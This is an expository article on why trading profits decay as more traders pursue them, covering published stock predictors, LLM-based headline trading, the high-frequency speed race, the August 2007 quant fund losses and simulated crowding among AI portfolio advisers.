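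Costs stop this process earlier. If the strategy costs 2% a year to run, funds have no reason to enter once competition has cut the return before costs from 4% to 2%. The profit is then gone, but a researcher who measures returns before costs will see them fall by only half.

### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies, using US data up to 2013. The average predictor returned 0.582% a month during the period its original study covered, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower than in the original period during the interval before publication, and 58% lower after publication.

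The gap before publication, nearly five years on average, helps separate overfitting from competition. Researchers try many predictors and publish those that work, so some will have looked good by luck. That luck should disappear in new data, whether or not anyone has read the study. But most rivals can't trade on a predictor until they learn about it from the publication. Some traders will have seen early drafts, and their trading may account for part of the 26%. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, and the remaining 32 percentage points as their minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

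Trading became cheaper over the decades, which might also have lowered returns. Because the predictors were published in different years, McLean and Pontiff could account for this by comparing published and unpublished ones in the same month, and the fall after publication was still 53%.

Returns did not decline steadily within each period. In the first year after the original data ended, they were about the same as before, although any effect of overfitting should have appeared immediately. Monthly returns then dropped by more than 0.2 percentage points, often before even a working-paper version of the study was online. The drop grew to about 0.4 points in the third and fourth years after publication, shrank to 0.2 in the fifth, and averaged 0.34 after that. Estimates for such short periods are noisy, but they suggest that the split between luck and competition is less exact than the headline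 percentages imply.

Luck can't easily explain the changes in how people traded. After a predictor was published, trading volume in the shares it selected rose by about 19%, adjusted for the general growth in trading. Investors had already shorted the shares on the predictor's sell side more than those on its buy side, and this difference roughly tripled after publication.

After publication, a predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors and stopped moving with those of unpublished ones, presumably because the same funds were trading many of the published strategies. Some funds borrowed more to make up for falling returns, which made this crowding more dangerous in August 2007.

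### Which predictors lost the most

Predictors with the highest original returns lost the most, roughly in proportion to those returns. The regression implies that a predictor that had earned 1% a month lost about 0.55 percentage points after publication, and one that had earned 0.4% lost about 0.22. High returns attract more rivals, but they are also more likely to be partly due to luck, so this pattern fits both explanations.

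Trading profits fell more for predictors based only on market data, such as prices and trading volumes, than for the rest. They fell the least for predictors that compare a company's market price with its accounts. Both differences were small relative to their margins of error.

Predictors that relied on large, liquid shares with stable prices generally had lower returns both before and after publication. Rivals can trade such shares cheaply, so they have reason to keep competing until returns are lower. However, McLean and Pontiff found much weaker evidence that the returns from these predictors also fell more after publication. Of their six measures of how easy the shares were to trade, only the dollar value of trading was associated with a clearly larger fall.

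### Other countries

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. They found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States, even though anyone can read a finance journal.

| Average return, % a month | Original period | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all shares weighted equally | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
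| US, weighted by company value | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Other markets, weighted equally | 0.37–0.48 | 0.44–0.60 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Other markets, weighted by company value | 0.25–0.38 | 0.24–0.43 | 0.20–0.37 |

The ranges cover different groups of countries and different ways of combining them. In the United States, the estimated falls after publication were 62% and 66%, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. For the other markets, the estimates ran from a fall of 19% to a rise of 42%.

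Jacobs and Müller conclude that most predictors reflect real mispricing and that overfitting explains little of the US decline. Their best evidence is that foreign returns were about two thirds as large as the original US returns, even after the original period. Most of the predictors came from US studies, so few researchers could have overfitted them to these foreign data.

They also note that foreign returns did not drop when the original period ended. This is weaker evidence against overfitting, because choosing predictors that happened to do well in US data would have inflated only the US returns. Foreign returns would have stayed level even if overfitting caused the whole early US decline.

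### Whether the predictors were real

Other researchers have asked whether the predictors worked in the first place. Hou, Xue and Zhang found that 65% of 452 anomalies failed an ordinary test of statistical significance, according to the newsletter article *Pockets of Replicability*. Much of the problem came from microcaps, the smallest listed companies. They make up about 61% of US stocks by number but only 3% by value, so they can dominate the results of a study that weights every stock equally. A strategy whose returns come mainly from microcaps can also absorb very little money.

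*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion. It used a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence on each factor with prior expectations and evidence on related factors. Most factors replicated, fell into 13 broad themes and held up in new data from 93 countries. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global, respectable and repeatable* gives the paper's replication rate as 82%, compared with 35% in more pessimistic research. Pedersen's firm, AQR, has a commercial interest in the result because it runs funds that trade on such factors, but the foreign data are a useful check.

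High replication rates are compatible with large falls in returns, because a factor can lose half its return and still reliably earn more than zero. The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment website, argues that returns should fall after publication in a working market, because traders who learn of a mispricing will act to correct it.

### Limits to arbitrage

Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop traders from removing a mispricing. They include price impact, the cost of borrowing shares to sell short, and the risk that a mispriced share will become even more mispriced before it recovers. In the example of the $100 million funds, funds stop entering when the return has fallen to the level of costs, so the return that survives is 2% if costs are 2% and 0.5% if costs are 0.5%.

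This would explain why US returns fell without disappearing, and why predictors still work in small companies and foreign markets. It also implies that returns abroad should fall where trading is cheap and profitable. Jacobs and Müller tested this with predictors that were originally about equally profitable in the United States and in seven other large markets. For equally weighted shares of companies larger than the New York Stock Exchange median, returns after publication fell by 25 to 38% abroad and by 76 to 82% in the United States.

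Some of the missing foreign decline therefore appears under these conditions, but the evidence is thin. Only three of the twelve versions of the test showed a statistically reliable decline abroad. Jacobs and Müller attribute the remaining gap to barriers that keep investors from moving freely between markets.

A return can also survive because it compensates investors for risk. Many investors will avoid a strategy that loses heavily in recessions, even after reading that it earns more on average. The return that remains after publication could come from such risks, from trading costs or from mispricing that rivals have not yet corrected. Whatever the cause, a trading agent that relies on a typical published US predictor would earn, on average, less than half the return in the original study, before its own costs.

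### Trading on headlines with ChatGPT

Large language models gave many investors a similar new skill within a few years. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, studied a simple use of this skill. In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, they gave GPT-4 news headlines and asked whether each was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. Their portfolio bought shares with good news and shorted those with bad news. For overnight news, it traded when the market opened and closed its positions at the end of that day.

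The headlines covered 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have included the later prices.

GPT-4 interpreted the news well. On 93% of days, the shares with good news had outperformed those with bad news by the time the market opened. But investors who first saw the news overnight could not buy at the previous day's closing price. After the opening, the portfolio made money on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

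After earnings reports, prices initially moved an average of 3.4% in the direction GPT-4 indicated, then showed no reliable further movement. After news of share dealing by company insiders, prices initially moved only 0.7%, but then moved another 0.26% in the same direction. GPT-4's readings of both kinds of news would count as correct on a benchmark of financial understanding, but a trader could profit only from the news about insiders.

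The profits also depended on very low trading costs, because the portfolio replaced nearly all its positions every day. It gained about 700% over the whole period before costs, but only a little over 100% if each purchase and later sale cost 0.1%. At 0.2%, the strategy was unprofitable. The price movements after the opening that GPT-4 predicted were more than five times as large in small companies as in others, so the best opportunities were in shares where a large fund's trades would quickly move the price.

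Lopez-Lira and Tang tracked the strategy over time using its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary. The figures below are annualised Sharpe ratios before costs. Their margins of error are approximate and depend mainly on the length of each period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | ±4 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | ±2 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | ±2 |
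| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | ±3 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang see the decline as suggestive evidence that investors were using language models to trade on the same news. In their theoretical model, a trader with a good language model profits from the gap between the language model's assessment and the current price. As more traders use equally good language models, their orders close the gap sooner. Monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to more than 1.5 billion by the end of 2023.

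The timing only partly supports this explanation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so its users can't have caused much of the drop from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022. Professional investors may have contributed, since Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research showing that hedge funds and other asset managers sharply increased their use of generative AI in 2022.

The figures are also imprecise. The fall from the first period to the last is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but no change between consecutive periods is larger than chance would normally produce. McLean and Pontiff could compare published and unpublished predictors in the same month, which ruled out many other explanations. Lopez-Lira and Tang had only one strategy and one wave of adoption to study, which, as they acknowledge, makes it much harder to separate the effect of language models from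 other changes in the market.

### Whether AI will make profits decay faster

Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, expects wider use of AI to speed up the decay. The hypothesis in the title is that prices reflect whichever interpretation of the available information is most common among trading algorithms. One consequence concerns signals that language models find in text, such as how precisely executives speak when they discuss their results. Simonian proposes that the alpha from such a signal declines as

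αₜ = α₀ × e^(−λt) × (1 − aₜ)

Here α₀ is the initial alpha, t is the time in years, λ is the rate at which the market learns the pattern, and aₜ measures, from 0 to 1, how widely investors have adopted similar AI strategies. If λ is 0.3 and adoption reaches 0.3 after two years, 38% of the alpha remains. In Simonian's simulations, modest increases in the learning rate or the speed of adoption shorten a strategy's useful life from several years to less than two.

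These results depend on assumed values, not market data. The formula also implies that alpha eventually disappears even if adoption stays at zero; with λ at 0.3, only 5% would remain after ten years. By contrast, the predictors that McLean and Pontiff studied still earned about 42% of their original returns more than five years after publication. Signals from text may fade faster, but the formula omits the costs that keep rivals from competing a return down to zero.

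Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, make an even stronger prediction. In their model, if all investors rely on similar AI systems, alpha after costs is zero despite heavy spending on AI. Their evidence that funds' portfolios are becoming more alike also comes from simulations.

Simonian accounts for costs in a separate argument, which starts from a paradox that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If prices already reflected all information, investors could not earn back the cost of research. They would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect the information. Some mispricing must therefore remain so that investors can recover the cost of finding it.

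Cheaper research should reduce the amount of mispricing needed to make research profitable. Simonian argues that it could sometimes have the opposite effect, because investors can now test huge numbers of patterns and will find many false ones. Someone who tests 10,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% significance level will find about 500 that appear to work. If several traders find the same false pattern and buy the same shares, they push up the price and temporarily make the pattern look real.

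Testing a signal on new data would expose many of these mistakes, but it takes time. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.22, the headline strategy's figure for early 2024, would typically need more than two and a half years of returns to show a statistically significant profit. Simonian points out that the language model behind a signal may have changed by then, so the results would no longer apply to the model in use. A firm can avoid this by keeping a fixed version of the model, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did with GPT-4. But if its rivals upgrade theirs, even a statistically significant profit would have been earned against weaker competition than the firm now faces.

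## The speed race in high-frequency trading

A trader can get much better and earn no more if rivals improve just as fast. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, have spent heavily to become faster than one another. They became many times faster, but the profit they were competing for stayed about the same. Elsewhere in finance, published stock-return predictors became less profitable as more people traded on them.

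### How latency arbitrage works

Latency is the delay between an event and the moment a trader's response reaches the exchange. Latency arbitrage means profiting by being the first to trade at a price that many traders know is outdated. In the standard example, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades on exchanges around New York both track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour, but one can move a few milliseconds before the other.

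Market makers are firms that offer at any time to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and they earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a share in the fund is worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01.

1. The future rises in Chicago, so a share in the fund is now worth $100.10.
2. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer to sell at $100.01.
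3. Other firms see the same rise and send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If an order to buy comes first, its sender gains 9 cents a share and the market maker loses 9 cents. If the cancellation comes first, nobody gains.

Traders call taking the outdated offer "sniping". Sniping requires no private information. If a market maker and nine equally fast firms see the news at the same instant, the market maker's cancellation will arrive first only one time in ten.

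Market makers recover these losses by charging investors a wider spread. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model this as a balance between the two. In a simplified version where every price jump has the same size J and n investors trade between jumps, the balance is

n × h = J − h

where h is half the spread. The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is the prize for sniping. With a jump of 10 cents and nine investors, h is 1 cent, as in the example. The nine investors pay 9 cents between them, which is exactly what the fastest firm can win. Reaction time appears nowhere in the equation, so the prize would be the same if every firm became ten times faster.

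### Shorter opportunities, same profit

Budish and colleagues used millisecond price data from 2005 to 2011 to look for moments when a trader could profit by buying either the S&P 500 future or the matching fund and selling the other. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at around 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, with no sign that competition was reducing it.

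The prize persists because every price jump leaves some quotes outdated, and the fastest trader profits by trading at them. Competition determines who gets the money and how fast they must be, but has little effect on how much there is to win.

The speed race raised firms' costs. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives the example of Spread Networks, which spent $300 million in 2010 on a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13 and was soon obsolete. In the paper's model, firms keep entering until their total spending on speed equals the prize, so investors ultimately pay for the equipment. Sniping alone is zero-sum, since the winner's gain is the market maker's loss, but the spending on speed makes the contest negative-sum for the firms.

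Budish and colleagues estimated that arbitrage between this one pair of instruments was worth about $75 million a year. That figure is hard to extend to the rest of the market. Price records show that an opportunity existed, but not how many firms tried to take it.

### Counting the losers

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) solved this problem with a new kind of data, the London Stock Exchange's message records. These include orders that arrived too late and the exchange's replies that they had failed. Ordinary exchange records leave out such orders because they change nothing. At the request of Britain's financial regulator, the exchange supplied about 2.2 billion messages, covering 43 usable trading days in 2015 and the 350 largest listed companies.

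The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the later one could not be a reaction to the earlier one. The results below are for the 100 largest companies.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per company's shares | 537 a day, about one a minute |
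| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Time taken up by races | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |
| Races won by the top three firms | About 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |

Almost none of these races happen by chance. If messages arrived at random, two would arrive within 500 microseconds of each other only about four times a day per company.

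The top six firms also accounted for about 85% of the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%, while the second most successful won 18% and lost 27%. A firm therefore had to be extremely fast to compete, but even the fastest often lost. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

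Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers taken in races but took only about 20% themselves. Much of the money therefore went from slower market makers to a few very fast firms, and the slower firms had to recover it from other investors. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at £53,400 for every £1 billion traded outside races, or about half a basis point (0.005%). Investors paid an average of just over 3 basis points to trade immediately instead of at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Eliminating the races would have cut this cost by about 17%.

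The 17% depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It falls to 7% with a limit of 50 microseconds and rises to 42% with a limit of 3 milliseconds. Applying the London results to stock markets worldwide gives a total prize of about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). This assumes that other countries' markets work like London's, which Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge is a large assumption. They also accept that the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about.

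Daily race profits rose and fell roughly in proportion to trading volume. Nine weeks of data can't show whether the prize stayed constant over the years as firms became faster, so the evidence that it did still comes mainly from the S&P 500 pair.

### What a latency test would have missed

A developer could easily have benchmarked these firms' trading systems by sending each one a price change and timing its response. The benchmark would have accurately shown the systems getting steadily faster from 2005 to 2011. But it would have predicted profit poorly, because the payoff in a race depends only on rank.

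Suppose three firms compete for the 9-cent prize in the earlier example, chance decides ties, and the spread stays the same. Firm A's earnings before equipment costs would be as follows.

| Reaction times of A, B and C (milliseconds) | A's average gain per jump |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 3 cents |
| 5, 10, 10 | 9 cents |
| 5, 5, 5 | 3 cents |
| 10, 5, 5 | 0 |

If A halves its reaction time, its income triples until the others do the same, then returns to its original level. But if the others upgrade and A doesn't, A earns nothing, even though its score on the latency test hasn't changed. Each firm therefore has good reason to pay for speed even if it expects its rivals to do the same.

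A faster firm beats a slower one whatever strategy the slower one uses, so there are no rock-paper-scissors cycles, and rivals don't need to find a weakness in A's program. The latency test would rank the firms correctly if it were precise enough. A test accurate only to the millisecond could not have separated the winners from the losers in London, where half the winning margins were below 46 microseconds. The test can't measure the value of an improvement, because that depends on how fast the other firms are at the time.

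The share of races a firm wins against its current rivals would be a better measure. Each firm knows which of its own orders failed, so it could track this share without the exchange's full records. The firm would need to update the figure regularly, because a rival's new equipment could quickly make it out of date.

### Whether faster trading helped investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it has made trading cheaper and prices more accurate, and good evidence supports both claims. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to publish updated quotes automatically for one group of shares after another. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that this change encouraged algorithmic trading and that spreads on large companies' shares narrowed. In a 2014 study of trading on Nasdaq, Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency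 traders tended to push prices towards their lasting values and trade against temporary errors.

Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading lowered costs overall, but they point out that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before much of the race for milliseconds and all of the race for microseconds. Even if replacing floor traders with computers saved investors a lot of money, making trading a few microseconds faster may not save them any more.

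The same distinction applies to price accuracy. Investors may benefit when prices reflect news within seconds instead of minutes, but it is hard to see who benefits when a price adjusts 10 microseconds sooner. Budish notes that a company publishes quarterly earnings only about once every 8 billion milliseconds, and usually while the market is closed.

Faster exchanges can still help sometimes. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), Menkveld and Marius Zoican showed that a faster exchange lets market makers update their offers sooner but also exposes them to more sniping. In their model, spreads widen only if news arrives often compared with ordinary investors' orders. The case against the speed race is therefore strongest for heavily traded instruments that react constantly to prices elsewhere, such as the S&P 500 fund.

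### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose to keep the computers and change the rules of the exchange. Instead of processing orders continuously, it would hold an auction at short, regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second:

1. During the interval, the exchange collects orders without showing them to other traders.
2. At the end, it finds a single price at which the amount on offer matches the amount wanted.
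3. Everyone who was willing to trade at that price does so, whatever their order's time of arrival within the interval.
4. If too many orders compete at exactly that price, each gets a proportional share.

This makes small differences in speed matter much less. A firm that is 46 microseconds faster than its rival gains an advantage only if the news breaks so late in the interval that only the faster firm can still get an order in. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that would happen less than once in 2,000 times.

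*Libra* (2019) calculates the slower trader's chances if traders in the same batch are equally likely to get the prize. If L is the length of the interval and d the slower trader's delay, its chance of winning against one faster rival is

½ × (L − d) / L

A trader who is 1 millisecond slower than a rival wins 25% of the time with a 2-millisecond interval and 33% with a 3-millisecond interval. With a 100-millisecond interval, the slower trader would win 49.5% of the time.

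Auctions should also shrink the prize, an effect this calculation leaves out. In the earlier example, several firms know that the fund is worth $100.10 and see an outdated offer at $100.01. In a continuous market, the first firm to arrive pays $100.01. In an auction, a firm that bids $100.05 loses to one that bids $100.06, so competition pushes the price close to $100.10. The market maker then loses almost nothing even if it fails to cancel its offer, so it can charge investors a narrower spread. Firms would then compete mainly on how well they price the fund.

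Batching also has drawbacks. Investors have to wait for the next auction, and longer intervals between auctions leave them unsure for longer whether they have traded.

No major exchange had replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), though several have tried related ideas. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes periodic auctions at Cboe Europe and at Deutsche Börse's Xetra, which run alongside continuous trading, so firms can still race there. Use of these auctions grew after European rules capped trading in "dark" venues, which hide orders before they trade, so the growth is not clear evidence of demand for protection from faster traders. OneChronos, a newer trading venue, is also based on auctions.

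The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to update the prices of certain orders before a fast trader can trade against them, but it doesn't change whose order arrives first, since it is the same for everyone. Other exchanges have proposed their own delays, and regulators have ruled on them case by case.

Exchanges may have little reason to do more to reduce the value of speed. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish, explains that modern stock exchanges make their money by selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed less valuable would reduce demand for its own fast data feeds and for space beside its computers.

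## August 2007: many funds selling the same positions

A strategy can also fail because too many others hold the same positions, even if no rival is trying to beat it. In the second week of August 2007, a group of quantitative hedge funds lost large sums within three days. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow heavily and sell short, and quantitative funds, or "quants", choose shares with computer models. Most of these funds were also market-neutral, meaning that they bought one set of shares and sold short an equal amount of others.

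*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry had lost 5 to 30% since the start of the month. The US stock market as a whole rose on the first two days of the losses. The funds looked independent because they belonged to different firms that kept their methods secret, and each fund typically held several hundred positions.

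### A simple strategy as a stand-in

Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on several thousand US shares. Each day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The amount invested in share i is

−(1/N) × (Rᵢ − Rₘ)

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all N shares, and a negative amount means a short sale. If the average share rose 1%, one share rose 3% and another fell 1%, the strategy shorts the first and buys an equal amount of the second.

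This "contrarian" strategy makes money when the previous day's price movements reverse. They often do, because an investor in a hurry to sell pushes the price down only temporarily. The strategy loses money if prices keep moving in the same direction, as they may when someone sells a very large portfolio over several days. Unusual losses can therefore reveal a large, unannounced sale.

The strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to growing competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. The figures ignore trading costs, and in 1995 no fund could have adjusted positions in nearly 4,800 stocks every day. Trading also became cheaper over the period, so a real fund's return probably fell less steeply.

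A fund can make up for a falling return by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo define leverage as the total of long and short positions divided by the fund's own capital. Their baseline is 2:1, or 100 of shares bought and 100 sold short for every 100 of capital. To match the strategy's 1998 return, a fund would have needed leverage of

2 × (average return in 1998 / average return in the current year)

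| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 9.0 |

These are calculations of what funds would have needed, because Khandani and Lo had no data on what the funds actually borrowed. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) describe leverage of 4:1 to 10:1 as quite common among such funds.

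### Three days of losses and a rebound

Leverage of 8:1, about the level needed in 2006, multiplies the baseline returns by four. The last column below starts at 100 on the evening of 6 August and assumes the fund resets its positions to eight times its capital every evening.

| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Value of the fund at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | 95.4 |
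| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | 84.6 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | 74.9 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | 92.6 |

At 2:1 leverage, the strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week, which was not unusual. At 8:1, the result depended on what the fund did during the week. A fund that closed all its positions on Thursday evening lost a quarter of its money. One that reset its leverage every evening lost about 7%, because it had smaller positions when prices recovered. One whose lenders let it keep its positions the same size throughout lost less than 4%.

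### How a loss forces sales

Many funds couldn't keep their positions because lenders limit how much a fund may borrow against its equity, the part of its positions that it owns outright. For example, a fund with equity of 100 and positions of 800 is at its limit if its lenders cap positions at eight times equity.

1. Prices fall by 3%. The positions are now worth 776 and the fund has lost 24, which leaves equity of 76.
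2. The positions have risen to 10.2 times equity, although the fund has bought nothing.
3. Eight times 76 is 608, so the fund must sell 168, more than a fifth of its holdings.
4. Its sales push prices down for every fund that holds the same stocks.

In general, a fund with equity E and leverage L that suffers a price fall of d must sell

E × L × (L − 1) × d

to return to its original leverage. After the same 3% fall, a fund with leverage of 2 would have to sell only 6. Four times the leverage therefore means 28 times the forced sales.

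The damage also depends on how many funds follow the same rule. Suppose that every 1,000 of sales lowers prices by 0.5%. If the fund in the example sells alone, its 168 of sales lowers prices by less than 0.1%. If ten identical funds sell, prices fall by another 0.84%, and each fund loses a further 5 and has to sell about 36 more. When market-neutral funds cut their positions, they sell the shares they own and buy back those they had shorted. This lowers the prices of the first group and raises the prices of the second, so the funds can all lose money while the market as a whole hardly moves.

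Forced selling can also begin abruptly. *Fire sales forensics* (Cont and Wagalath, 2012) gives the example of a fund with equity of 10 and assets of 100 that may not exceed leverage of 12. The fund can absorb a fall of up to 1.8% in the value of its assets without selling, but a 5% fall forces it to sell 35. In the paper's simulations, such selling made asset prices move together even when the news affecting each asset was independent. Diversification therefore gives less protection during a forced sale than past prices would suggest.

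### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo propose that the losses of August 2007 began when at least one large market-neutral portfolio was sold off, or "unwound", in a hurry:

1. A large fund or a bank's trading desk suffers losses elsewhere, possibly on US mortgage debt, and needs cash or wants to reduce risk.
2. It closes its share positions because they are easier to sell than mortgage debt.
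3. Other funds with similar positions lose money and reduce their own holdings, which causes further losses.
4. The selling ends, prices recover, and new buyers may speed up the recovery.

Funds could easily have held similar positions without copying one another. They searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same few commercial risk models.

The rebound is strong evidence for a temporary sale. If the strategies had simply stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to return so quickly towards their earlier levels. Losses were also worst among several groups of intermediate-sized companies, where such funds were most likely to trade. The smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk, and those of the largest offered little profit. In August 1998, by contrast, the contrarian strategy showed no sign of stress, even though the collapse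 of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was forcing large sales in bond markets. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds traded both bonds and shares then, and that share-trading funds had less money and borrowed less.

*When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) also treats the episode as a shortage of buyers that affected even the shares of large US companies, which are normally among the easiest to trade.

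The follow-up study tested the hypothesis with records of individual trades. Khandani and Lo ranked the shares of the S&P 1500, an index of US companies, by five measures that quantitative funds commonly use, such as past price growth and the ratio of accounting value to market price. If funds were closing portfolios built on these measures, trading should have been unusually heavy in shares at the top and bottom of the rankings. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between shares, though they had never explained more than 5% before July.

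In these data, the selling seems to have begun in July, with bursts on the mornings of 1 and 6 August, before the losses that made headlines. Fast trading firms that normally act as market makers, but have no duty to keep trading, probably added to the damage. A version of the contrarian strategy that trades every five minutes, much as such firms do, made money every day from 23 July to 3 August and lost money every trading day from 6 to 13 August. The worst day was 8 August, when Khandani and Lo think many of these firms withdrew. Traders who could afford to buy then did well. Contrarian positions opened that day and held for five days earned 8.2%, even with only 2:1 leverage.

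There is therefore good evidence of a large sale of similar portfolios, but it doesn't identify the first seller or show whether a lender forced it to sell. Several managers may have decided to reduce risk at the same time without realising how many others held the same shares. The link to mortgage losses rests mainly on timing. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative, and their simple strategies can only approximate what the funds were doing.

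### Why the backtests missed it

A backtest could have measured the contrarian strategy's past returns correctly and still given no warning. It would have had the fund in the leverage example sell its 168 at the recorded price. It couldn't show what would happen if nine other funds sold at the same moment, because the fund didn't know their positions and the price record contained no comparable event. Even a stress test based on August 1998, the obvious choice, would have been reassuring.

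Testing the strategy on new data, the usual remedy for overfitting, wouldn't have helped either. The strategy could have passed such a test every day until July 2007, because its profits were real and the mass sale hadn't happened yet.

Low measured risk also encouraged funds to borrow more. Strategies that buy what others are selling dampen price movements, which makes the strategies look safe. The contrarian strategy's daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of only 0.52%. By that measure, its loss over the three days was 7.6 standard deviations, which should practically never happen. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo reply that a model that makes such events look this improbable must be measuring risk wrongly. In the follow-up, they quote Rothman, an investment-bank analyst, who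 wrote that the risk models were "not calibrated for quant managers/models becoming our own asset class".

Better share selection would not have removed this risk. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and short those with even ones. The rule is meaningless, but if one large fund closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money. A useful stress test would therefore have to estimate how much money follows similar strategies and simulate the funds selling at once.

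Even a fund that knew the danger would have had a reason to keep borrowing. If all funds agreed to borrow less, a mass sale would be less likely, but any one fund could earn more than its rivals by breaking the agreement. Investors who compared funds by their returns before August 2007 would have favoured the ones that borrowed most.

### AI advisers with similar views and similar rules

AI systems that manage portfolios for many ordinary investors could create a related problem. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents form views on 20 large US stocks, choose portfolios for their clients, apply automatic risk rules and place the trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. About 30% cut their holdings by half when a client's portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often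 after large market movements.

Kohli distinguishes two dangers: crowding, which comes from similar views, and mass selling, which comes from similar risk rules. Agents that like the same stock buy it and sell others, which can push individual prices far from their normal levels but leaves most of the money in the market. When volatility rises, many agents with similar risk rules reduce their total holdings at once, even if they disagree about which stocks are best.

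Kohli measures mass selling by how far the agents' own trading lowers the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop was 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Market volatility barely rose, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15%, so a regulator that watched only volatility would miss the danger.

At first, one company's model served about 80% of the agents. Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

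| Change | Effect on mass selling | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten model providers with equal shares | +0.2% | ±5 |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% | ±6 |
| Limiting the agents' total trading when it becomes heavy | −35% | ±4 |
| The last three together | −63% | ±4 |

Using more models didn't reduce mass selling, because the agents still followed the same risk rules and reacted to the same volatility. The three measures that worked all changed how agents reduced risk or carried out trades. Together they cut mass selling by about two thirds, at no measurable cost to clients. The reduction stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied assumptions such as price impact and how many agents used the rules.

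The best remedy depended on the agents' selling rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying their settings cut mass selling by 65%, while spreading out trades cut it by only 19%. When all agents sold after losses, spreading out trades cut it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

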